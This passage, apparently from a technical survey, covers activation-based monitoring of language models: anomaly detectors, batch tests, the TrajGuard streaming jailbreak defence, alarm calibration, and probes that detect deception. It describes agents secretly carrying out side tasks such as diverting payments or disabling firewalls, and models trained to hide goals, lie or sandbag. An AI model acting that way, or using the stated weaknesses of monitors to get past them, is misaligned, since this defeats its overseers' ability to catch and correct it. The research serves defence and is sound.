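Running several activation-based detectors together would probably add little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE features. These correlations show that the detectors succeed on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same inputs. AUROCs for Llama were near 1 on half the tasks and near 0.5 on the rest, so almost any two reasonable detectors would correlate strongly.

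A different kind of measurement estimates how much the model's answer would change if the output of each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention block, were replaced by its average. Its correlation with Mahalanobis distance was only 0.60. Detectors based on it were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

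### Finding the direction in unlabelled data

Johnston and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving the detector the unlabelled test data. Their best method, which they call quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data has the same variance in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data varies most, and scores each input partly by its distance from the trusted mean along that direction and partly by its overall Mahalanobis distance. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance alone.

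The high-dimensional calculation suggests why this works. If half the test inputs are shifted by 5 standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction is 7.25 times its normal value. The detector can use this excess variance to find the direction and then measure nearly the full shift along it. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 1.000 on six of nine tasks. On Llama, where the arithmetic tasks left almost no room for improvement, half of the gain came from the sentiment task, where the score rose from 0.541 to 0.789.

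Anomalies were common in this test data and would be much harder to find if they were rare. If only 1% of inputs had the shift, the variance in that direction would be about 1.25 times normal, and with 4,096 coordinates and a few thousand inputs, chance alone produces larger increases. The method also needs a collection of anomalous inputs before it can detect them well, so an operator can use it to reduce a recurring problem but cannot rely on it to catch the first case.

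A simpler way to use the unlabelled data is to fit a second Gaussian to it and compute a likelihood ratio against the Gaussian fitted to trusted data. On Mistral this scored 0.828, barely better than the Mahalanobis distance. The second Gaussian describes a mixture of normal and anomalous inputs, so it is a poor substitute for one fitted to labelled harmful inputs.

### Setting a threshold on easy data

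These AUROCs do not show that a usable threshold exists. They measure how well the distances separate hard questions answered honestly from hard questions answered by the faulty rule, but the operator has to set the threshold on trusted data, which in these experiments contained easy questions. Suppose the squared distances are around 4,000 for easy questions, 5,000 for hard questions answered honestly and 6,000 for hard questions answered by the faulty rule. The AUROC is then 1, but a threshold set on the easy questions flags every hard one, including those answered honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The remedy is to include difficult, legitimate cases in the trusted data, which requires somebody who can verify the answers to them.

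### Testing a batch of inputs

A detector can also apply a two-sample test, which checks whether a group of inputs could have come from the same distribution as a clean reference set. The test can detect a shift too weak to stand out in any single input, because averaging across inputs partly cancels their chance variation but preserves a shift they share.

In a batch of n inputs, suppose a fraction f are shifted by δ standard deviations in the same direction. If the test measures the squared distance of the batch's average activation, in units of the average's own chance variation, the shift adds

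n f² δ²

to it. For 1,000 inputs of which 100 are shifted by 5, this is 250, or about 2.8 standard deviations with 4,096 coordinates. A single shifted input adds 25. Averaging the 1,000 individual distances instead would give a rise of only 0.9 standard deviations, so it is better to combine the activations before measuring distance.

The contribution is proportional to the square of the shifted fraction, so the signal weakens quickly as that fraction falls. If 10 of the 1,000 inputs were shifted instead of 100, the contribution would fall from 250 to 2.5, and the operator would need a batch of 100,000 inputs with the same shifted fraction to restore it.

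Tests that compare averages also miss changes that don't affect the average. A batch can match the reference in both mean and covariance and still be distributed differently. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) constructs changes like this and finds that a kernel two-sample test detects them. Such a test compares how close the batch's points are to one another with how close they are to the reference points.

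*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur et al., 2025) introduces SparKer, a test for rare anomalies that lie inside the normal range. SparKer places a few Gaussian bumps, usually five, in the space of activations and adjusts their positions and heights to describe where the batch is denser or sparser than the reference. The bumps start wide, so that the test can search the whole space, and gradually narrow. To measure how large a difference chance produces, the researchers run the same procedure on 300 batches resampled from clean data. The batch's p-value is the share of these clean runs that give a larger difference.

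One experiment with SparKer mixed imitation lines, written by Llama 3 70B, with lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. A separate text encoder turned each line into 384 numbers. With 50 imitations in a batch of 1,000 lines, SparKer detected nearly every contaminated batch at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean ones. Its detection rate was at least five times that of the other tests. In an experiment with images, it detected 46% of batches in which 1% of the images were anomalous, while methods designed to find outliers detected less than 20%.

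The Dante experiment also shows why distance can fail to detect anomalies. The imitations overlapped with the genuine lines, so a single imitation would not look unusual. But many of them began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that never occurs in the poem, and together they formed a cluster where the reference had few lines.

Jailbreak attempts may leave a similar trace when an attacker sends many variants of one prompt. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from 2026, applies a batch test to a language model's activations to look for this trace. The test needs a reference set free of attacks but no examples of attacks. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The activation patterns it found divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped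 in an elaborate scaffold, along nearly perpendicular directions. Harmless prompts divided the same way, so part of the signal may come from a prompt's format rather than its harmfulness.

Any batch test gives its result only after the batch is complete, which is too late to stop a harmful reply. The result applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the inputs responsible, although SparKer helps by scoring each input by how overrepresented its neighbourhood is. A large batch also makes harmless changes statistically significant. For example, a new group of users or a revised prompt template would shift the activations of many inputs at once. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes a partial remedy, testing whether the new data contains substantively more outliers than the reference rather than whether the two are identical. This would suppress alarms about small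 changes, but it would also miss the clusters of ordinary-looking inputs that SparKer is designed to find.

### When to add a one-class detector

A one-class detector is most useful alongside a two-class monitor when the operator expects kinds of harm that the labelled examples do not cover. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored only 0.642 at detecting the faulty rules, while the Mahalanobis distance, which used no labels, scored 0.816.

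If the two-class monitor already stores its inverse covariance, adding the detector takes little extra computation because the monitor also computes the distance to the safe mean. The operator should give that distance its own threshold and send flagged inputs to a reviewer. Blocking them automatically would penalise people for unusual requests, and the distance provides no evidence that those requests are harmful.

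Before relying on the detector, the operator should test it on several planted anomalies, since a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. If it performs near chance on most of them, the reviewer's time is better spent on other work. If it finds real incidents, the reviewer can label them and add them to the two-class monitor's harmful examples. If the incidents resemble one another, a few dozen should be enough for the two-class monitor to detect that kind of harm better than distance can.

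A batch test is better for detecting campaigns of many similar inputs, if the operator can wait for the result. It could run daily on stored activations, while the two-class monitor checks each request as it arrives.

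## Scoring a response while it is being written

A monitor that checks only the prompt can miss a jailbreak, because the activations may drift towards the harmful region only once the model starts writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues found that the average jailbreak stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B but crossed over almost immediately on Vicuna-7B.

Scoring every new token lets a monitor detect when a reply is becoming unsafe and stop it partway. But the monitor then has to combine hundreds of noisy scores into one decision, and each score is another chance for a harmless reply to trigger a false alarm.

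### TrajGuard, token by token

TrajGuard's benign and malicious Gaussians, one pair for each of its eight layers, describe activations reduced to their 64 main principal components. Each covariance then has only 2,080 distinct entries, few enough to estimate well from thousands of example instructions. As the model writes, TrajGuard repeats these steps for every token:

1. At each layer, average the activations of the last three tokens and project the result onto the 64 components.
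2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to each mean, using that class's own covariance, and take the difference r = d_benign − d_malicious.
3. Average r over the last eight tokens, leaving out the most extreme values.
4. Average the results over the eight layers to get r̄.
5. Update a running score, p_new = 0.8 p_old + 0.2 r̄, which starts at zero.
6. Pause the reply if p has reached the threshold for three tokens in a row.

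The monitored model then acts as the judge. Under fixed instructions, it reads the user's request and the unfinished reply and answers SAFE or UNSAFE. An UNSAFE answer ends the reply. Otherwise, TrajGuard resets p to zero and the model continues writing.

The smoothing adds a few tokens of delay. If r̄ jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there, p passes the threshold on the fourth token and the pause comes on the sixth.

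The score r resembles a log-likelihood ratio, but it omits the determinants and uses unsquared distances. Omitting the determinants is harmless because they only add a constant, which can be included in the threshold. Using unsquared distances changes the ranking of inputs, but it also makes the score less extreme for activations far from both means.

The rule for choosing layers is harder to justify. It ranks layers higher when a small push in a random direction moves a jailbreak's activation out of the malicious region. An activation already outside the region needs no push, so the rule could favour layers where jailbreaks don't look malicious. Anyone copying the method could instead choose layers by how well they support detection on held-out replies.

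### What TrajGuard achieved

Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 5% succeeded with TrajGuard. The often-quoted 95% block rate includes attacks that would have failed anyway, but TrajGuard stopped about 92% of those that would have succeeded. It did worst on Mistral 7B, where 10% of attacks still succeeded.

Most pauses came 18 to 33 tokens into the reply, though one elaborate role-play attack took about 86. Requests written in cipher were harder to stop. TrajGuard only halved their success rate, from 29% to 14%, even though a model has to decode such a request to answer it, which should expose the meaning to a monitor reading its activations. Replacing the judge with a text classifier trained on similar attacks lowered the rate to about 7%. Evidently the Gaussian stage had flagged many of the attacks that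 succeeded earlier, and the original judge had let them through.

On Vicuna, TrajGuard caused no false alarms on 200 ordinary instructions. Without a defence, the model refused 37% of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, and TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points to that rate. Removing the judge increased the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 points, so the Gaussian stage could not have worked as a defence alone.

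The whole system added 5.2 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it from the judge. In a test with replies capped at 128 tokens, the Gaussian stage alone added 0.8 milliseconds per reply, and the full system added 190 milliseconds. Running the judge every 40 tokens, with no Gaussian stage, added 750 milliseconds and gave the same false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks that version stopped, so the test shows that the Gaussian stage saves time but not that it improves detection.

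How long the score must stay high matters a great deal, as these results on Vicuna show:

| Tokens in a row above the threshold | Attacks that succeed | Added false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 |

### Mean, maximum or moving window

TrajGuard's moving window is one of several ways to combine token scores. Suppose harmless tokens usually score −1 and harmful ones +5. One 500-token reply contains a 20-token harmful passage. Another is harmless but contains one alarming word that also scores +5.

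| Method | Harmful passage | One alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 |
| Highest 20-token average | +5 | −0.70 |

The mean dilutes the harmful passage, and the maximum does not distinguish the two replies. The window separates them clearly, but its length here happens to match the passage's. With a 200-token window, the harmful reply would score only −0.4.

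Using the maximum score also causes trouble for real probes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that isolated keywords set off false alarms in harmless exchanges. Requiring evidence from several windows and penalizing uneven scores improved the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages its scores over a sliding window during training because one false flag blocks the rest of a streamed reply.

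A builder also has to fit the probe for the tokens it will score. When Sadeghi and Becker applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the maximum score, the AUROC fell. Refitting on activations averaged over the text did about as well as using the last token. TrajGuard runs a similar risk because its Gaussians come from instructions rather than responses.

*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reruns a whole-text classifier on each longer prefix of the reply, so it doesn't need to combine token scores. It also suggests a more permissive threshold early in a model's reasoning, when the model may just be repeating a sensitive question.

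### Covariance across the tokens of one reply

Averaging activations loses information about which features occur together. Suppose coordinate 1 responds to a dangerous chemical and coordinate 2 to instructions. In one reply, half the tokens have the activation (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In another, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both replies average to (0, 0), but the covariance between the coordinates is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The chemical and the instructions appear at the same tokens only in the first reply.

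The builder of a class-conditional monitor computes its covariance once, across many labelled examples, and then keeps it fixed. The monitor computes the covariance across tokens separately for each reply and treats it as evidence about that reply.

Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) applied the idea to models of DNA, where a pattern's effect can depend on the structure around it. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted it for language models in their early-fusion covariance probe. "Early fusion" means that the probe joins the layers together before it learns anything from them:

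1. For each token in the last user and assistant turns, take the activations from six layers, rescale each to the same size and join them into one vector. With 4,096 coordinates per layer, the vector has 24,576.
2. Use one learned matrix to reduce each vector to 64 numbers, and average these over the tokens.
3. Use a second learned matrix to get another 64 numbers per token, and compute their covariance C across the tokens.
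4. Shrink C with a weight of 0.1 towards a round cloud, add a tiny constant to each variance, and take the matrix square root S.
5. Compute 256 features of the form aᵀSb, where a and b are learned vectors.
6. Feed these features and the 64 averages into a linear classifier.

Training sets all of the probe's weights, about 3.2 million, from labelled transcripts. The probe stores no mean or covariance for either class, so it is not a class-conditional monitor in the usual sense. On held-out examples of falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.997, compared with an average of 0.925 for single-layer linear probes. The covariance may not account for all of the improvement, since the larger probe also reads more layers and tokens.

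The covariance needs at least two tokens and is unreliable with only a few. After ten tokens, it can describe variation in at most nine of the 64 directions, and shrinkage fills in the rest. Hollinsworth and colleagues apply the probe to agents after each completed step. They add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the scores for the answers "Yes." and "No." To run the probe on every token, a builder could keep running totals for the average and covariance, but would have to test it on unfinished replies.

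### Hundreds of chances for a false alarm

Suppose each token of a harmless reply has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alarm in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

To keep the rate at 1% per reply, the rate per token would have to be about one in 50,000.

Neighbouring tokens produce similar activations, so their false alarms tend to cluster, and the rate per reply is usually lower than it would be if tokens were independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the tokens depend on each other. If the false-alarm rate is p per token, the rate for a reply of n tokens is between p and the smaller of np and 1. In this example the range is 1% to 100%, so the token rate alone is almost useless for predicting how often users will be interrupted.

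For TrajGuard, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign streaming scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, but the Gaussian stage called the judge 0.06 times per ordinary instruction. If the percentile refers to individual tokens, repeated testing within each response would explain much of the difference.

To limit false alarms across a whole reply, the operator runs the monitor on harmless replies, records the highest score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This accounts for the correlation between tokens without modeling it. The harmless replies should be as long as those the monitor will score in use. If token scores were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 100-token replies would flag 9.6% of harmless 1,000-token replies.

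Each response counts as one case, however many tokens it has. By Gao's calculation, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The minimum is 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 299 for a limit of 1%. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) sets thresholds on the maxima of whole responses, but its calibration set contains only 28 safe responses, too few for 95% confidence in even the 10% limit.

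### Calibrating one threshold by risk control

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. The monitor receives a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. A harmless sequence counts as a false alarm if it triggers the alarm at any step.

They calibrate the threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control picks the most sensitive threshold for which

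(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of harmless calibration sequences, R is the share of them that raise an alarm and ε is the target rate. With 199 sequences and a target of 5%, it allows nine false alarms. This keeps the rate below 5% on average over possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set can give a higher one. The second method requires the rate to stay below the target for all but a small share of calibration sets. Gao's exact version of that stricter rule, at 95% confidence, would allow only four false alarms in 199.

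Schirmer and colleagues compared both with e-valuators, which are sequential tests. At each step, an e-valuator estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the scores so far are in unsafe sequences than in safe ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio is high enough. If the true probabilities were known, the ratio would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a safe sequence of any length. But an e-valuator has to estimate these probabilities, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematical answers by Mistral 7B. Another version avoids this by setting its cut-off from the highest ratios in a further set of safe sequences.

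The simple threshold performed well. With the stricter calibration, it caught about as many mathematical errors as the second e-valuator. It caught more than the e-valuator on harmful single replies but fewer on multi-turn conversations. It raised alarms earlier in all these tests, about halfway through the incorrect mathematical answers. The timing comparison counts only the sequences each method caught, so part of the difference could come from the methods catching different sequences.

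The scores in these tests came from separate verifier models, not activations, but the calibration works the same way for any score. Calibration cannot make a weak score more accurate. When Schirmer and colleagues used the model's own token probabilities instead of the verifier, the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%. The guarantee also assumes that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution.

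### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything that looks harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice the user only asked it to review. The payment has the right name and amount, so a monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the payment with the user's earlier request.

To isolate this kind of harm, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of trajectories (full records of an agent's messages and actions) that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. Three guard models did no better than chance at picking the unsafe trajectory in each pair, but a direction fitted to the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

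This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content. Noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because directions fitted to separate halves of the same kind of data had similarities of 0.81 and 0.87. This is a reason for a class-conditional monitor to store a separate mean for each kind of harmful content. If the two kinds are equally common and shift the activations by the same amount, the direction towards a single shared mean captures only about 71% of each shift.

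Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six collections of agent trajectories. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes:

| Monitor | Familiar collections | Collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer probe, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The probes lose most of their lead on unfamiliar collections, where the simple linear probe with Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.3, below the best guard. The probes read a separate model's activations as it processes the finished trajectory, which takes about 40 milliseconds. An operator could run them after every step to stop an agent midway, but Jiao and Anderson trained and tested them only on complete trajectories.

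Gao tested monitors that run before an agent acts, using tasks in which a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. The agent tried each task ten times, and Gao set thresholds using the highest score among each task's safe attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt when its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of tasks. Another monitor's threshold was meant to allow false alarms on 10% of tasks, but it raised them on 18.7%. An excess this large would rarely occur by chance, so the calibration tasks were probably not representative of the test tasks. For a second set of tasks, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

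## Detecting deception

A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. A model's statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a lie only if the model represents Canberra as the capital. To label examples of lying, the monitor's builder therefore has to establish both what is true and what the model represents as true.

Most of the detectors in this section are trained probes, and none fits a Gaussian to each class. They are therefore only indirect evidence about class-conditional monitors, but they show how much detection performance depends on the labels and on the situations each class contains.

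### Establishing what the model believes

The usual test is to ask the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the model as an ordinary assistant and discard any question it gets wrong. If the model later contradicts this default belief, they count the reply as a lie, even if the model is playing a role. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also requires that somebody instructed the model to deceive. A model that plays a flat-earther without such an instruction is lying only by the first definition.

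Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Context.** The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model contradicts it under some pressure or incentive, but affirms it when the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- **Training.** The model did well on training data that it could not have learned without absorbing the fact.

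They call a falsehood contextual if the first kind of evidence establishes what the model believes, because a reader can then find the lie in the transcript. All other knowing falsehoods, such as a denial of a hidden goal, are introspective, and identifying one requires knowledge of the particular model. Well-known facts are an intermediate case, since we can assume any competent model knows them.

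How a model was trained can be misleading evidence of whether it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence in most of them that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time on new tasks.

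Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models and kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of these models used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked. As they acknowledge, checking the reasoning this way is circular. Finding the hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that another method can detect.

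### The FIBS dataset and its four probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. They used contextual falsehoods and well-known facts because the labels then hold for any competent model, so one dataset can train probes for many models.

About 76% of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, the assistant gives an answer that is true or false, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which word goes with lying. Another 18% are built around models' own replies in deception games or under pressure to lie. The remaining 6% are special cases, such as assistants that misreport what a tool returned. The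 researchers estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, using a stronger language model as the reference.

They trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers:

| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it combines them | Weights for Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | One linear probe per layer, averaged | 24,582 |
| Small neural network | Last one | One network per layer, averaged | 6.3 million |
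| Covariance | Last user and assistant turns | Mean and covariance across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Last user and assistant turns | Small transformer across tokens and layers | 7.3 million |

All four, including the covariance probe, learn their weights by minimising the same loss as logistic regression.

### Catching an agent with a hidden task

The researchers then tested whether these probes could catch AI agents doing something their users had not requested. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job, and in half the runs its system prompt also assigns a secret task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends for a trip, and the secret task is to send $5,000 to someone else. The test covered 14 scenarios and 700 runs per agent. BashArena has 628 system-administration and programming tasks, with secret tasks such as disabling a firewall or downloading malware.

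A language model marked the step where each agent started its secret task, and every step from then on counted as positive. The researchers scored each step by again comparing the probe's readings for "Yes." and "No." after a question about unrequested actions.

The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest text monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning had 97.7% and 97.6%. At a 1% FPR the differences were much larger. This table compares the covariance probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same BashArena steps:

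| Agent | AUROC, Haiku | AUROC, probe | TPR at 1% FPR, Haiku | TPR at 1% FPR, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes outperformed every text monitor of this kind, but their results on SHADE-Arena include exceptions. On Kimi K3 at a 1% FPR, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the positive steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra at a 5% FPR, Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe caught 78.9%. Some text monitors caught nothing at a 1% FPR, partly because the scoring treated a refusal to judge a step as maximum suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to judge about 5% of the harmless steps, so it could not reach a 1% FPR.

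On BashArena, the researchers used a more specific follow-up question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general one caused more false alarms in long runs. On Qwen3.5-397B, the specific question raised the probes' AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.06. Without it, the covariance probe would probably have scored lower than Haiku.

The probes had another advantage over the text monitors, which never saw the system prompt that assigned the secret task. That prompt was still in the agent's context when the probes read its activations. A probe could not succeed just by recognising the prompt, because steps before the secret task began counted as harmless, and these made up 35% of the harmless steps for Qwen3.5-397B. But the agent could use the prompt to identify which actions served the secret task, while the text monitors had to work that out without it. An agent that acquired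 a bad goal in training would have no such prompt, so the probes might do worse on it.

The researchers also set the thresholds using the same harmless steps they used to measure the false-positive rate. With more than 13,000 steps per agent, overfitting is a minor concern. A larger concern is the assumption that an operator will have harmless runs of the same tasks before setting a threshold.

The linear probe is the closest comparison to a class-conditional monitor with a shared covariance. It was less reliable than the larger probes. On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, it had an AUROC of 0.89, while the covariance and axial probes had 0.98. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, it was the best of the four probes at a 1% FPR, catching 45.6% of the positive steps, while the covariance probe caught 29.1%.

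### The same denial, true and false

A text monitor cannot detect a model's false statement about itself if nothing in the text indicates that it is false. To test whether probes can, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

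The results were more mixed across all eight models the researchers tested. Each model had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the researchers compared its denials of its own goal with its honest denials of the other models' goals. The axial probe's AUROC was above 90% on five models, 81% and 83% on two that held a secret belief about the user's gender, and only 63% on one trained to fail mathematics questions deliberately. At a 2% FPR, the probe detected a median of 40% of the lies.

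A much simpler method did about as well as the probe in this test. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe, and caught a median of 39% of lies at a 2% FPR.

The probe's failure on the mathematics model shows how hard the label problem is to avoid. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal unless something in the conversation brings out the behaviour. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but if researchers can reclassify any missed lie as a sincere statement, no result would count as a failure of the probe. A second tool for reading activations also did worst on this model, but it scored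 80%, so the probe probably missed some signal.

A model's belief can also depend on the situation. One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud company, but only when its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of this model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. If a model acts on a goal only under certain conditions, an auditor who never creates those conditions may miss the goal.

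Cooney and colleagues had reported much weaker results on the other seven models and their close relatives. Their best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, while the axial probe reached 0.94 in the most similar comparison. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers, so the larger architecture and other differences, including the training data, may both have contributed to the gap.

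Thresholds caused some of the failures in the earlier study. A standard linear probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, close to chance. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary instructions no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 calibration of the original version of that probe. Correcting it reduced the reported TPR at a 1% FPR from at least 96% to 73.2%.

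The FIBS probes have also detected lies that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive topics and had another language model grade the answers. On the models with at least nine billion parameters, every probe separated clearly deceptive answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The comparison left out the 81% to 92% of answers that the grader placed between those extremes, which are presumably harder to classify.

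The training data is also unlike ordinary use. Most of it is artificial, the monitored models wrote almost none of it, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. The agent tests show that probes can transfer from such data to long, realistic tasks, but only when somebody adds a suitable question after each step. An operator who scores ordinary replies without added questions cannot assume the same performance.

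### Different kinds of deception

Earlier work found that a probe fitted to one kind of deception often misses others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 logistic-regression probes on Gemma 2 9B. For each training pair, the researchers gave the model the same factual statement under an honest system prompt and a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens so the probes could not learn whether the statement was true.

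The choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance, compared with 70.6% for the wording of the prompts. On Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how varied the prompts were, but a builder should still spend more time on the prompts than on the choice of layer.

On ten deception datasets, a probe with the standard prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they wrote prompts for 16 types of deception and generated separate data for each type. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types, but was among the three best probes on only eight. Several types also overlapped; for example, probes for exaggeration, evasion and white lies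 gave very similar scores.

False alarms also varied with the prompts used to fit the probe. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about known software faults. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. A probe fitted with prompts about overt lies did not flag it.

The information needed to detect these lies was usually present in the activations. Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars investigated why probes trained on other data fail to use this information in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained a logistic-regression probe for Llama-3.1-8B on deception in role-play. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on sandbagging,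 which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

They then reduced the same role-play activations to about 8 to 15 principal components, chosen using labelled examples from each target dataset. This raised the two weaker results to 0.929 and 0.832. The role-play data therefore contained a signal that transferred, but the original probe had also put weight on features specific to role-play. Choosing the components with the most variance, as TrajGuard does, did not help on the two harder tests.

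An operator may not need a separate probe for each kind of lie. One probe trained on all of FIBS, which covers many kinds, worked well on agents. When Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of training examples at 15,000 or more, adding families changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.015. Adding examples continued to help up to the full dataset. Perhaps a moderately varied set is enough, and the narrow probes failed because they were trained on only one kind of contrast.

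### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The clearest account of how training examples can mislead a truth probe comes from Jayabahu. In the ally-and-rival game, let T be the secret bit and A the answer that the game expects:

With an ally, A = T

With a rival, A = 1 − T

Suppose a builder fits one probe to predict T and another to predict A, using only conversations with allies. The labels are identical, so the two probes are identical. With rivals the labels are opposites, which gives

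AUROC for A = 1 − AUROC for T

The truth probe that scored 0.006 on rivals therefore scores 0.994 as a probe for the expected answer. Its low score does not show that the model had erased or hidden the truth. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap between two labels "perfect aliasing".

The 0.006 is an average over three training runs in which Gemma 2 9B learned to lie to rivals because it was rewarded for doing so. It lied in every rival conversation that Jayabahu tested. Both probes used logistic regression, and the one fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three runs.

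Aliasing makes such a reversal possible but not inevitable. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. Truth probes fitted only on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their conversations with rivals.

Testing the probe on more conversations with allies does not expose the problem. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Developers could tell which probe to trust only by using examples in which the truth and the expected answer differ.

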